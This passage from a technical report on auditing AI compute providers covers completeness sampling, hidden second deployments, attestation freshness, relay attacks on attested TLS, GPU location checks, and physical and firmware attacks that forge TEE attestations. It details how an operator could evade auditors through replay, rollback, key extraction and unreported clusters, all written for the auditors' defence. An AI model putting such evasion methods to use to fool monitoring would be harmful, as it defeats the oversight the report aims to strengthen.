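The second record also has to show who caused each event. In one of Zhao's teaching examples, an agent's hash-chained log contains three emails and its signatures are all valid, but the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account. The auditor can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the same account. A provider's gateway should therefore record which customer account sent each request and which machine answered it.

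Tenants can also act as second writers by checking the log against their saved requests and receipts. They are a better check on overcharging than on unlogged use, because unlogged use lowers their bills.

*Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes receipts for the actions of AI agents, distinguishes checking each receipt from knowing that the set is complete. Someone who asks a log for all receipts with a certain reference cannot tell whether the operator withheld some, and the log's search index may lack an entry that the log contains. The proposed remedies include downloading the full log and searching it locally, or sending every receipt to several independent logs and querying them all. An auditor should likewise ask the provider for the whole request log rather than the results of a search.

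### How many events to check

Sometimes checking every event is too expensive, for example because tenants have to find the saved requests by hand. The auditor can then draw a random sample from the second writer's events and look for each one in the provider's log. If a fraction *f* of those events is missing from the log, each check finds the event present with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* checks do so with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one omission is

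1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With 1% missing and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Share of the second writer's events missing from the log | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

If a fraction *f* of these events is missing from the log, the auditor needs about 3/*f* checks to have a 95% chance of finding an omission, whatever the size of the service. If 300 checks find nothing missing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of these events are missing, but not that the provider logged every request. If exactly one of a million requests were missing, the auditor would have to check 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, so it may as well compare the full lists.

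The provider should deliver its checkpoint, which commits it to the contents of its log, before the auditor asks for the record of any particular request. Otherwise, the provider can write a missing record after being asked for it. After receiving the checkpoint, the auditor draws the sample, and the provider has to prove that each sampled record was already in the log.

The sample also has to come from the whole period and all customers. If the provider left out one customer's requests, 300 checks on other customers' requests will not reveal the omission.

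Even an honest provider may fail to log some events because of crashes and timeouts. If 0.1% of events go missing this way, 300 checks will find at least one omission about a quarter of the time. An auditor may therefore want to see several omissions before drawing a conclusion, which requires more checks. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of 1%, it takes 12,460 checks to have a 99% chance of finding at least 100 cases, compared with 460 checks for at least one.

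More checks cannot reveal events that never reached the second writer. If a tenth of the traffic bypasses the gateway and the provider logs none of it, every event sampled from the gateway could still match the provider's log, however large the sample.

### A second deployment

Suppose the provider runs another 100 GPUs in a different building and does not report them. It uses them to serve separate customers through a separate gateway, and perhaps keeps a separate signed log. The reported fleet still sends 1,440,000 records a day, with no gaps in the numbering. Every listed GPU sends its heartbeat, the energy totals agree with the readings, and the request log matches the outside gateway's record. The auditor finds nothing wrong because the records of the reported deployment are complete.

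In a similar arrangement, which Nagaraj compares to a hidden second set of books, the owner submits accurate telemetry for one model while a second, unreported model helps to answer customers. One of Nagaraj's defences against unreported changes is a secret set of test questions whose correct output distributions the auditor knows. The auditor can detect the hidden model if it affects the answers to those questions, but the questions never reach a hidden deployment that serves only selected customers or only trains models.

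Nagaraj proposes hardware attestation for the hidden model and assumes that the auditor rejects any output without a valid signature. But customers of an unreported service may never show their outputs to the auditor, and a training job produces no outputs to show.

### Does the second writer cover every route?

An auditor can block the gateway to test whether all customer traffic in one building passes through it. If any customer still receives an answer from that building, there is another route. The test should be unannounced, because a provider with advance warning could temporarily stop using the other route.

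Blocking can also reveal connections that nobody remembered. When Dai and colleagues repeated their aider experiment on a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, a component of aider could no longer download its list of model settings. It fell back to a much lower limit on answer length, and seven runs ended after a single call. They had to set the limit by hand and rerun the test. The failure was good evidence that the isolation worked, because the network had blocked a connection they had not planned for.

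A short test covers only the minutes it runs, so the auditor also needs evidence about the network over a longer period. Rinberg and colleagues' design assumes that one server, the gateway, handles all traffic between the inference machines and the outside world, and it lets a message leave the data centre only if the message answers a recorded request. To verify this, the auditor would trace every cable that leaves the building and install its own traffic meters on them. The metered total should equal the traffic the gateway recorded plus other traffic the auditor can account for, such as backups. A large unexplained remainder would show that the gateway is missing some traffic.

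The auditor can also pick 300 requests at random from the tenants' own files and look for them in the gateway's record. If all 300 are there, the gateway probably missed less than 1% of those tenants' requests.

None of this would reveal a training job that sends nothing out of the building. To find one, the auditor needs the independent inventory and perhaps readings from the electricity company, which is also a second writer. The meter would not easily reveal a small job. Ten GPUs drawing 700 watts each use 7 kilowatts, about 1% of what 1,000 such GPUs use, and the power needed for cooling may vary by more than that with the weather. A hidden cluster of several hundred GPUs in the same building would be much easier to detect.

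Evidence about other buildings has to come from chip sales, rental contracts, bank payments and people who worked there, and is unlikely ever to be as complete as a list of cables in one room. Zhao argues that a claim must specify its scope, its records and who writes them before anyone tests it. A claim about all customer requests served from one named building in March could meet that standard, and the tests above could strongly support it. A claim about every GPU the company controls first requires a reliable list of those GPUs.

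## Can old or borrowed evidence be detected?

An auditor with a reliable list of GPUs and a full set of records from each one may still be looking at last month's activity or at a machine in another building. Checking a record's signature uses only the record, the signature and the public key, so the result is the same a second after signing or a year later. Evidence of when and where a machine produced a record has to come from the record's contents or from how it reached the auditor.

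### Replay, relay and rollback

Suppose GPU 417 is training an undeclared model today. The provider could hide this by replaying the GPU's records from yesterday, when it was serving customers, or by relaying today's records from GPU 583 under GPU 417's name.

A third option is rollback, restoring a machine or a log to an earlier state. If the provider restores GPU 417's log from a copy made just after noon, the log holds 721 records in a valid hash chain, and the provider can then append different records for the afternoon. An auditor who holds a checkpoint from 14:00, when the log had 841 records, will detect this because no consistency proof can connect that checkpoint to the new log.

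Rolling back a machine is harder to detect. An ordinary virtual machine restarted from a noon snapshot has no record of what it signed that afternoon, so it will eventually sign a second record number 844, and the provider can show the auditor whichever version it prefers. Confidential virtual machines are meant to stop the host from restoring old memory, but the provider still controls the disk, so a program that saves its sequence number there may read an old number after a restart.

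The provider can also reinstall an older software release with a known flaw, and the attestation for that release will be genuine. The auditor should therefore remove outdated releases from its list of accepted hashes. It should also keep in its own storage the highest sequence number it has seen from each machine.

Like relay, rollback can't be detected with a nonce, because a machine that has gone back to an earlier state can still answer a new challenge correctly.

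### Three ways to show that evidence is recent

RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, covers three methods of establishing that evidence is fresh: synchronized clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers (Birkholz et al., 2023, *RATS Arch & Terms*). An epoch identifier is a value that a distributor sends to everyone at intervals. Machines include it in their evidence until the next one arrives.

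| Method | Clocks | Storage | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | None on the machine, and only a timer at the verifier | Each nonce the verifier has issued, until it expires | A challenge and a reply for every check |
| Timestamp | Trustworthy, synchronized clocks on both sides | None, unless the verifier also has to detect reuse within the accepted period | The record alone |
| Epoch identifier | Only at the distributor | The current identifier and usually the previous one, on both sides | One broadcast per epoch, then the record alone |

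A nonce works only if the machine could not have known it in advance. Tsyrulnikov requires the party checking freshness to supply the nonce, because a machine that picks its own can reuse an old reply. The nonce must also have at least 64 bits of randomness. The verifier has to perform a new check each time. In Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment*, which describes how AI agents verify each other, a request for fresh evidence bypasses the store of earlier results.

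With timestamps, the verifier accepts a record if

now − maximum age ≤ time in the record ≤ now + allowed clock error.

If the maximum age is five minutes, the provider can present the same record repeatedly for five minutes. Audits face a larger problem when the provider sets the machine's clock. The provider can move the clock forward on Monday, have the machine sign records dated Tuesday, and then use the machine to train a model on Tuesday.

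Epoch identifiers remove the need for trustworthy clocks on the machines. *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025) proposes a format for the identifiers and calls the distributor an "Epoch Bell". The proposal was still an Internet-Draft in July 2026 (IETF, *Epoch Markers*, 2026). With five-minute epochs, the distributor would send each GPU in the example fleet 288 messages a day, compared with 1,440 for a challenge every minute. Records made just before a change of epoch arrive just after it, so the verifier has to accept the previous identifier too, and a record could then be almost ten minutes old. The distributor must also be independent of the provider, which could otherwise choose the identifiers in advance.

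An auditor can use timestamps for the minute-by-minute records and also send nonces at random times. Suppose the auditor challenges each GPU ten times a day and the provider shuts down the attested inference program on one GPU for a tenth of the day. The chance that at least one challenge arrives during the shutdown is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the provider does this with ten GPUs, the chance rises above 99.99%.

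A recent signature can still cover an old reading. For example, a program could read a counter at 09:00 and sign that value with a new nonce at 14:03. The auditor should therefore check that the program takes its readings after the nonce arrives.

### One exchange, field by field

At 14:03 the auditor sends GPU 417 a nonce of 32 random bytes. An attested program on the GPU's machine reads the counters and signs a reply containing the nonce, the machine's identity, the artifact hashes, a sequence number, the counter values and the time. The table shows what the provider could falsely claim if the reply lacked one of these fields.

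| Missing field | False claim that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Nonce | The reply describes GPU 417 now, although the machine signed it yesterday with its clock set forward |
| Machine identity | GPU 417 answered, although GPU 583 did |
| Artifact hashes | GPU 417 is running the tested model, although it is running a smaller one |
| Sequence number | No records are missing since the last reply, although the provider deleted an hour of them |
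| Counter values | GPU 417 was idle, based on readings that the provider attached to a genuine reply |
| Time | GPU 417 signed the reply at 02:00, if the person hearing the claim did not see the exchange |

If every machine has its own key and the auditor's inventory links each key to a GPU, the signature already identifies the machine. The identity field is essential when several machines share a key.

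The auditor who sent the nonce needs the time field least. If the nonce went out at 14:03:00.0 and the reply came back at 14:03:00.4, the machine must have signed the reply between those times. The auditor can still use the time field to measure the error in the machine's clock to within 0.4 seconds, which makes later timestamps from that machine more informative as long as the provider cannot change the clock.

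A reply with all six fields still doesn't show which building GPU 417 is in or whether customers' requests ever reach it.

### Why verifiers must share their nonces

A large audit would probably run several copies of the verifier. If each copy keeps its own list of used nonces, a provider could send the same signed receipt for a customer's request to two copies, and both would accept it. The auditor would then count one request as two. To prevent this, the copies need a shared list, and each must check a nonce and mark it as used in a single step. Otherwise, two copies could both find the nonce unused before either marks it.

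*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that does this for messages to AI agents. The gateway rejects a message if its timestamp falls outside a window, 300 seconds by default, or if its nonce is already in the shared store. Old messages fail the timestamp check, so the store can eventually delete their nonces. If an auditor challenged every GPU in the example fleet once a minute and kept each nonce for five minutes, the store would hold about 5,000 nonces, or 160 kilobytes.

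A verifier that keeps its list of used nonces only in memory loses the list when it restarts. If it then accepts any nonce it does not recognise as used, it can accept an old reply. The safest course is to cancel every nonce issued before the restart and send new challenges, which requires one extra exchange per machine.

A failover to a backup store causes a similar problem. If the backup is two seconds behind when the main store fails, it is missing about 33 of the fleet's used nonces and would accept them again. The auditor can prevent this by having both stores record a nonce before accepting the reply, but then every check waits for the slower store. Alternatively, the auditor can cancel all outstanding nonces, as before.

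When the provider's machines restart, the sequence numbers in Tsyrulnikov's receipts start over, so verifiers must not treat those numbers alone as evidence of freshness. A random identifier for each start would let the auditor tell the new sequence from the old one, but it would not reveal records lost in between. A hardware counter that can only go up would show the auditor how many restarts took place, if the program advanced it at every start.

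When GPU 417 fails, an honest provider may move its work to GPU 583 within seconds. GPU 583's replies will carry a different identity and key, so they should also record the move. If GPU 583 kept using GPU 417's identity, which would be more convenient, the auditor could not distinguish a failover from a relay.

### Relay against attested connections

A challenge usually travels over an encrypted connection, and the auditor needs to know that the attested machine is at the other end. The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol protects most web traffic, and attested TLS adds hardware attestation to it. Two attacks can defeat attested TLS. In a diversion attack, the connection ends at the wrong machine. In a relay attack, an attacker in the middle presents a genuine machine's evidence as its own.

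*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses how a connection can be diverted to a different machine. Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol replace the certificate that normally identifies a website with attestation evidence. This evidence shows the client what software it has reached, but not whose machine is running it. According to slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, the attestation does not measure the host name, so a connection can end in a different data centre.

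*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026), accepted for the computer security conference ESORICS 2026, is the main study of relay attacks. It models seven ways to link attestation evidence to a connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. The methods use a client's nonce, the server's public key, a value derived from the start of the handshake, or a combination of these. ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, found a relay attack on each of the seven.

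A nonce alone cannot stop a server from relaying another machine's evidence. Including the server's public key in the evidence helps only while the matching private key stays inside the attested machine. The private key may leak through a software flaw, or the operator may have supplied it from outside. An operator-supplied key is the greater concern in an audit because the operator is the provider being audited. The auditor should therefore check that the attested program generates the key itself and never exports it.

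The underlying problem is that attestation during the handshake happens before the client has finished authenticating the server, while the keys that later protect the client's data depend on the completed handshake. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, with evidence that covers a secret known only to the two ends of that connection.

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists this flaw as CVE-2026-33697. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report the same weakness in other systems.

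| System | Reported status |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on AMD and Intel hardware | Acknowledged the flaw, then announced a new design |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published a security advisory on July 29, 2026; still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Meta's private AI processing | Still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |
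| Privasys | Moved to attestation after the handshake on September 4, 2026 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code | Archived on July 22, 2026 |

OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, based on a complex attack that requires local access. Those conditions make an attack by an ordinary thief less likely, but a provider already has local access to its own machines.

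Vendors dispute how much of the technology has to change. Oina and Miladinovic write in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that Cocos AI now links its evidence to the handshake keys and that this removes the flaw. Sardar and colleagues argue that only a link to the later keys, which encrypt the client's data, is enough. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two more advisories, both with a severity of 9.1. One concerned a verifier that could accept evidence whose linking field was empty.

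Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the protocol failed, not the hardware's root of trust. His company, Anjuna, sells confidential computing software, but the distinction is sound because the analysis did not break any chip's attestation key.

The researchers informed the IETF in January 2026. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) reports that one of the IETF's area directors, who each oversee several working groups, had asked for an exhaustive study of attestation during the handshake. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (Damore) reports that the IETF's SEAT working group, which develops ways to carry attestation over secure connections, is incorporating formal verification into its standards. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn on July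 23. Its successor adds a second attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues accept that this may prevent relay, but they see no reason to keep the attestation during the handshake. Their own paper is an individual draft and does not represent the IETF's position.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy, TLSLatch, which leaves existing applications unchanged. TLSLatch attests that the server's part of the current key exchange came from inside the protected machine, and the client's software holds back outgoing data until it has verified this. For 1-kilobyte requests, TLSLatch took 57% to 66% less time than a design that runs one encrypted connection inside another.

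Even a perfect link shows only that the auditor has reached an attested machine. A provider could keep a genuine machine for audits and send its customers to other machines. The auditor should therefore open some connections as an ordinary customer and request the attestation over those connections.

### Linking a GPU to its virtual machine

Confidential GPU systems have a similar gap between the virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia's GPU report includes a nonce but does not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. A malicious virtual machine could therefore obtain a genuine report from a GPU in another computer and present it alongside its own quote. A verifier that checked the two documents separately would accept both.

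Including a hash of the GPU's report in the virtual machine's quote, as PAL\*M does, shows that the virtual machine had the report, but does not by itself show that the report came from the GPU doing the work. Deriving the GPU's nonce from the auditor's nonce and the virtual machine's public key prevents reuse of an old report, but a second computer could still request a new report with the same nonce.

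The auditor can address this by checking that the program inside the virtual machine requests the report over its own encrypted session with the GPU and refuses to run a model on any other GPU. The quote then shows that this program was running, so the link depends on the auditor's code review as well as on the hardware.

A direct link in the hardware's own evidence would be simpler to check. Tsyrulnikov names a draft format for evidence about devices assigned to a virtual machine as a candidate for future receipts that cover GPUs. It is unclear whether Nvidia has closed the gap in newer firmware, so an auditor should assume it has not unless Nvidia documents the link for the exact GPU and firmware under audit.

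### Which machine, and where?

An attestation key identifies a chip but not its location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it owns, so that a client can reject evidence from any other machine. This helps a customer who trusts the organisation. In an audit, however, that organisation may be the provider being audited, so an outsider would have to check its list of machines.

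Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to identify rented GPUs without a manufacturer's key. They made a timing fingerprint of each GPU by measuring how long different parts of the chip took to reach different regions of memory. One GPU's fingerprint barely changed during six hours under full load, and a classifier distinguished that GPU from a different product with 100% accuracy. An auditor of a uniform fleet would need to distinguish GPUs of the same model, which is harder, and for this Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

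A machine's location can be estimated from network delay. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of the speed of light, so if a round trip takes *t* seconds, the machine is at most 100,000 × *t* kilometres from the computer that measured it. A test using 168 measuring points around the world placed one GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tried. Results depended heavily on having a measuring point nearby. In an earlier test of a machine in Sofia, the tightest limit on its distance from a measuring point was 3,168 kilometres, and the method could not rule out Reykjavik.

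A provider can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster, so a short round trip is good evidence that something nearby answered, while a long one proves little. But the computer that answered could be forwarding the challenge to a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this because a different GPU would produce different timings, but a provider that had recorded the correct timings could presumably send those instead. Alpay and Alpay describe the method as suitable for cooperative hosts.

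The distance estimates are also too coarse for some claims. Replying from a second building five kilometres away adds only about 0.05 milliseconds to a round trip, a difference that delays in ordinary network equipment can easily hide. To confirm that GPU 417 is in a particular building, the auditor would need to time replies from inside that building or inspect the machine in person.

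## Does hardware backing hold against the owner of the machines?

An auditor can inspect GPU 417 on site, but the provider's technicians can open the server on any other day, because the provider owns the building and the machines and sets the maintenance schedule. Engineers designed TEEs mainly for customers who rent a machine and want protection from hostile software on it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation works less well when the party running the chip can also take the server apart.

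A cloud company usually owns the hardware and also operates the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of confidential virtual machines, says openly that the design protects against the company's control of the hypervisor but assumes the company can be trusted with the hardware. Most customers can accept this, since a cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers with laboratory equipment. An audited provider may have a reason, so the auditor can't trust it with either the hypervisor or the hardware.

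### Forged attestations for under $1,000

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe a device they built that sits between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the type in current servers, and reads the encrypted traffic. It cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a provider has.

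The attack works because server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer who sees a value recur can learn about the data without decrypting it. Intel's earlier design for PCs did not have this weakness, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory, and server customers wanted up to a terabyte.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a fully updated machine that had Intel's trusted status at the time and ran on fifth-generation Xeon processors. With that key, they could sign any report on any computer, without a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a forged quote with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

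On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers instead took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The same attack could presumably take the key from an attested program that signs receipts for a model's answers. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without any protection. They combined a forged Intel quote with a genuine GPU report from another computer, so they did not have to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU.

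WireTap and Battering RAM, two related attacks from shortly before the DDR5 attack, worked only on the older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

Suppose the example fleet's 1,000 GPUs sit in 125 servers of eight. A stolen Intel key still identifies the chip it came from, so an auditor who expects 125 different chips will notice if the whole fleet's quotes are signed with one chip's key. But a provider that wants to train an undeclared model on ten GPUs needs to fake only two servers. Extracting both keys takes half an hour, at 15 minutes each. After that, the two servers can send valid-looking quotes, receipts and counter readings for an inference program they are not running.

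### Attacks that need only software

A provider may be able to forge attestation reports from some older processors even without opening a server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack that broke attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the host and be able to replace its firmware, as any server owner can.

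AMD had tried to prevent a flaw in old firmware from compromising newer versions. Each chip contains a secret seed. In simplified form, firmware version *v* receives a value made by hashing the seed 255 − *v* times, so version 10 gets the result of 245 hashes and version 11 the result of 244. Version 10 can compute version 9's value with one more hash but cannot reverse a hash to reach version 11's. Shen and Qin extracted the seed itself, and anyone who has it can compute the key for every version. A Milan processor's attestation can therefore report the latest firmware whatever the processor is running, and an auditor should no longer accept it as proof.

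University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach (2026), an attack that starts from an ordinary program on the GPU. The program corrupts the GPU's records of where data is stored and can then read and change anything in the GPU's memory. It then uses flaws in the driver to take over the whole computer. In one demonstration, changing a single instruction in an Nvidia library cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to almost zero while barely affecting speed. A hash of the weights taken earlier would not have revealed that change.

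The full attack took less than 20 seconds on an RTX A6000, a workstation card without a confidential mode. The researchers confirmed the driver flaw on other Nvidia GPUs, but this doesn't show that the full attack would work on an H100 in confidential mode. A provider already has administrator rights, so GPUBreach matters more because a tenant or an intruder could use it to gain similar control and falsify readings. Nvidia told the researchers that it might update its security guidance.

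### What the chipmakers promise

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, and keeps such attacks out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers them out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies exclude devices that watch or interfere with the memory of a running machine, but they do not exclude every physical attack. Memory encryption is supposed to stop a thief from reading memory modules after removing them, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains. *AMD SEV-SNP* also excludes voltage glitching, which disturbs a chip's power supply to cause errors, and attacks that open the chip's package.

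The guide argues that the recent attacks confirm the boundary was drawn in the right place. That is a fair reading of the documentation, because the chipmakers never promised more. But companies that sell services based on these chips often did. A reporter quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) counted more than a dozen organisations whose assurances were confusing, misleading or false. The article also quotes a security veteran who is surprised that physical attacks are excluded, because physical access is "the entire point". Auditors should side with him and treat an out-of-scope attack by the machine's owner as one that the hardware does not stop.

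A software update will not fix the problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption through microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. Replacing the encryption requires new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) describes waiting for that as unrealistic.

Intel's answer so far is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement by a machine's owner that it owns the chip. Like the certificates in *TEE Anchor*, the endorsement helps an auditor only if someone other than the audited party owns the machine. For example, if the provider rents its machines from a cloud company, the endorsement shows that the server is in a place where the provider's staff cannot open it.

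*Attestable Audit* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about TEEs that inspect secret source code. It recommends that a neutral party host them and suggests cloud companies, whose buildings are hard for outsiders to enter. An auditor could follow this advice for safety tests and model conversions, which need few machines. Moving a whole serving fleet to a neutral building would be far harder for a provider that has built its own data centres.

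### Failures that need no broken chip

The hardware's signature covers only what the hardware measured, so a provider may be able to change the program's behaviour through something unmeasured. The security firm Trail of Bits looked for such gaps in Meta's system for running AI features on private WhatsApp messages. The firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy.

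Several of the issues would matter just as much in a provider audit. Trail of Bits found that injected environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts) could compromise the confidential virtual machines. Hardware-description tables supplied by the host could also compromise them, because they can contain code that the virtual machine runs. The software also did not check the reported firmware version against the chip's certificate, and outsiders could not rebuild the virtual machine's image to confirm what the expected hash stood for.

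A program can also load a shared library at run time, and *Attestable Audit* points out that the library may change without changing the program's hash. The auditor then needs separate evidence about the environment that supplies the library. On rented machines, part of that environment belongs to the cloud company. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs the firmware's measurements, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google does not publish the source code or a way to reproduce the build. An auditor can therefore confirm that the firmware is Google's but cannot review what it does.

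Data is also exposed outside the protected area, where only ordinary encryption protects it. If that encryption ends at the provider's web server instead of the tenant's computer, the provider can add an instruction to the prompt on its way in, or edit an answer after the attested program has signed a receipt for it. The hashes in the receipt reveal such changes only if the tenant's software checks them against its own copies of the prompt and answer.

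The auditor has to reject machines in debug mode, which may let the host read or change the protected memory. The auditor also has to review the logging settings, because detailed logging can leak tenants' data even from a machine in production mode.

Revocation tends to be slow because the owner of a compromised machine must first report it to the chipmaker, which may then take time to revoke the machine's credentials. A dishonest provider will not report a key that it stole from its own server. Revoking old firmware does not help either, because Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated machine. After a known compromise, *Attestable Audit* requires the owner to update the platform and rerun the certified computation, since the old certificates no longer pass verification. For an annual audit, that could mean repeating months of checks.

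Finally, the auditor has to trust the chipmaker, because according to *TEE Anchor* the chipmaker knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* speculates that a government could legally compel a chipmaker to disclose such keys. This is a small concern in a commercial audit, since a chipmaker would risk its reputation by helping one customer cheat an auditor. It becomes serious when the audit is between rival states, because either side may doubt that a chipmaker in the other's jurisdiction could refuse a government demand.

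### An inspection of one private service

An inspection from August 2026 found several of these weaknesses in one service. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined Venice, a company that sells access to AI models and offers an encrypted tier. The user's computer encrypts each prompt to a key in an Intel TDX attestation. A gateway run by another company, Phala, decrypts the prompt inside a TEE and passes it to an attested router, which sends it to a machine with a GPU. Bednar verified the chain as far as its second machine and found these limits:

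| Finding | What an auditor could not establish |
|---|---|
| The gateway uses a development image and builds its code at start-up with the help of a stored cache | Exactly which code ran |
| An administrator's login key may be present, and the attestation doesn't show whether it is | That nobody could log in and change the program after launch |
| The settings allow public logs and debug error messages | That fragments of failed requests stayed private |
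| The gateway records its check of the next machine but does not stop if the check fails | That the prompt went only to a machine that passed |
| The serving software and the weights are outside the measured claims | Which model answered |

The last finding alone would prevent an auditor from using these attestations to show that a provider serves the model it tested. However, the report is a few days' work by one author, Bednar, who develops a program that connects to Venice. He describes what the configuration permits and does not claim that Venice or Phala misused it. He cites a separate review that he says reached the same conclusion, and still considers the attestations much better evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep logs.

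### Tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Sellers of secure hardware use three similar terms for different properties. A tamper-resistant device takes effort to open or alter. A tamper-evident device may be easy to open, but opening it leaves a trace that an inspector can find. A tamper-proof device would withstand every attack, but an auditor should not believe that such a device exists.

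Some tamper-resistant devices are also tamper-responsive, meaning they detect an intrusion and react, usually by erasing their keys. Four products on the market have the highest rating under the main US standard for such devices, according to *Part II*, a technical study of hardware for verifying AI agreements (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers broke an older model from one of the makers. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

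An auditor often needs only tamper evidence. To check a claim that the machines did no training last year, it is enough to learn afterwards whether somebody opened a server. Tamper evidence can't enforce a promise about future use, because a provider that no longer cares about being caught could break the seal. Enforcing that promise would require hardware that disables itself when someone tampers with it.

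### Seals, cameras and inspections

Inspecting a server for an attacker's device is a poor test, because once the provider has extracted a key, it can remove the device and keep forging reports. The auditor needs a seal that shows whether anyone has opened the server since the last visit.

The auditor must also seal each server before the provider has had a chance to extract the key, which is hard to ensure for a fleet that has been running for years. On Intel machines, the owner can do a factory reset that gives the platform a new identity. The auditor could watch the reset, seal the server at once and then accept only the new identity, so that any key the provider had extracted earlier would be useless.

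Petrie and Aarne suggest seals and round-the-clock cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. They acknowledge that people apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but argue that tampering with a large share of a data centre's machines would be hard to hide. Random checks are likely to detect tampering on that scale, but can easily miss tampering with a few machines. If an inspection always recognises a broken seal and the auditor checks 20 of the 125 servers at random, the chance of finding at least one opened server is about 91% when the provider has opened 13, but 30% when it has opened only two. With two opened, the auditor would have to check 97 servers to raise the chance to 95%.

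When a memory module or fan fails, a technician has to break the server's seal to replace it, and the provider could disguise an attack as a repair. The auditor therefore needs someone present whenever a server is opened, or at least a camera that covers the technician's hands and whose recordings the provider cannot edit. Alternatively, the provider could keep spare machines and leave failed servers sealed until the auditor's next visit.

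### Hardware built for verification

Petrie and Aarne propose going further with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A small, open-source computer called a guarantee processor would monitor each AI chip, and an enclosure would protect it from tampering. The processor could measure power use or network traffic itself and sign a statement that the work complied with an agreed rule, without revealing the model. They compare four ways to add such checks to AI chips:

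| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software in existing TEEs | Fastest to deploy | Only as secure as the existing hardware |
| New firmware for existing chips | Harder to replace than software | Needs the manufacturer's help and can fail under physical attack |
| A separate processor, for example in the network card | Can be added to existing machines | Easier to detach from the chip it monitors |
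| A processor built into the AI chip | Hardest to remove or deceive | Would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development |

They judged in April 2025 that TEE software might be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to attack it. TEE.fail weakens that argument, because a technician could carry out the attack in half an hour with $1,000 of equipment, and few people would need to know.

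A guarantee processor in the network path could monitor the data entering and leaving the GPU. This would cover much of the traffic in a training job spread over many servers, but traffic from a job that fits inside one server might never cross that path. With access to the GPU's memory, the processor could check more, although Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify what it reads there.

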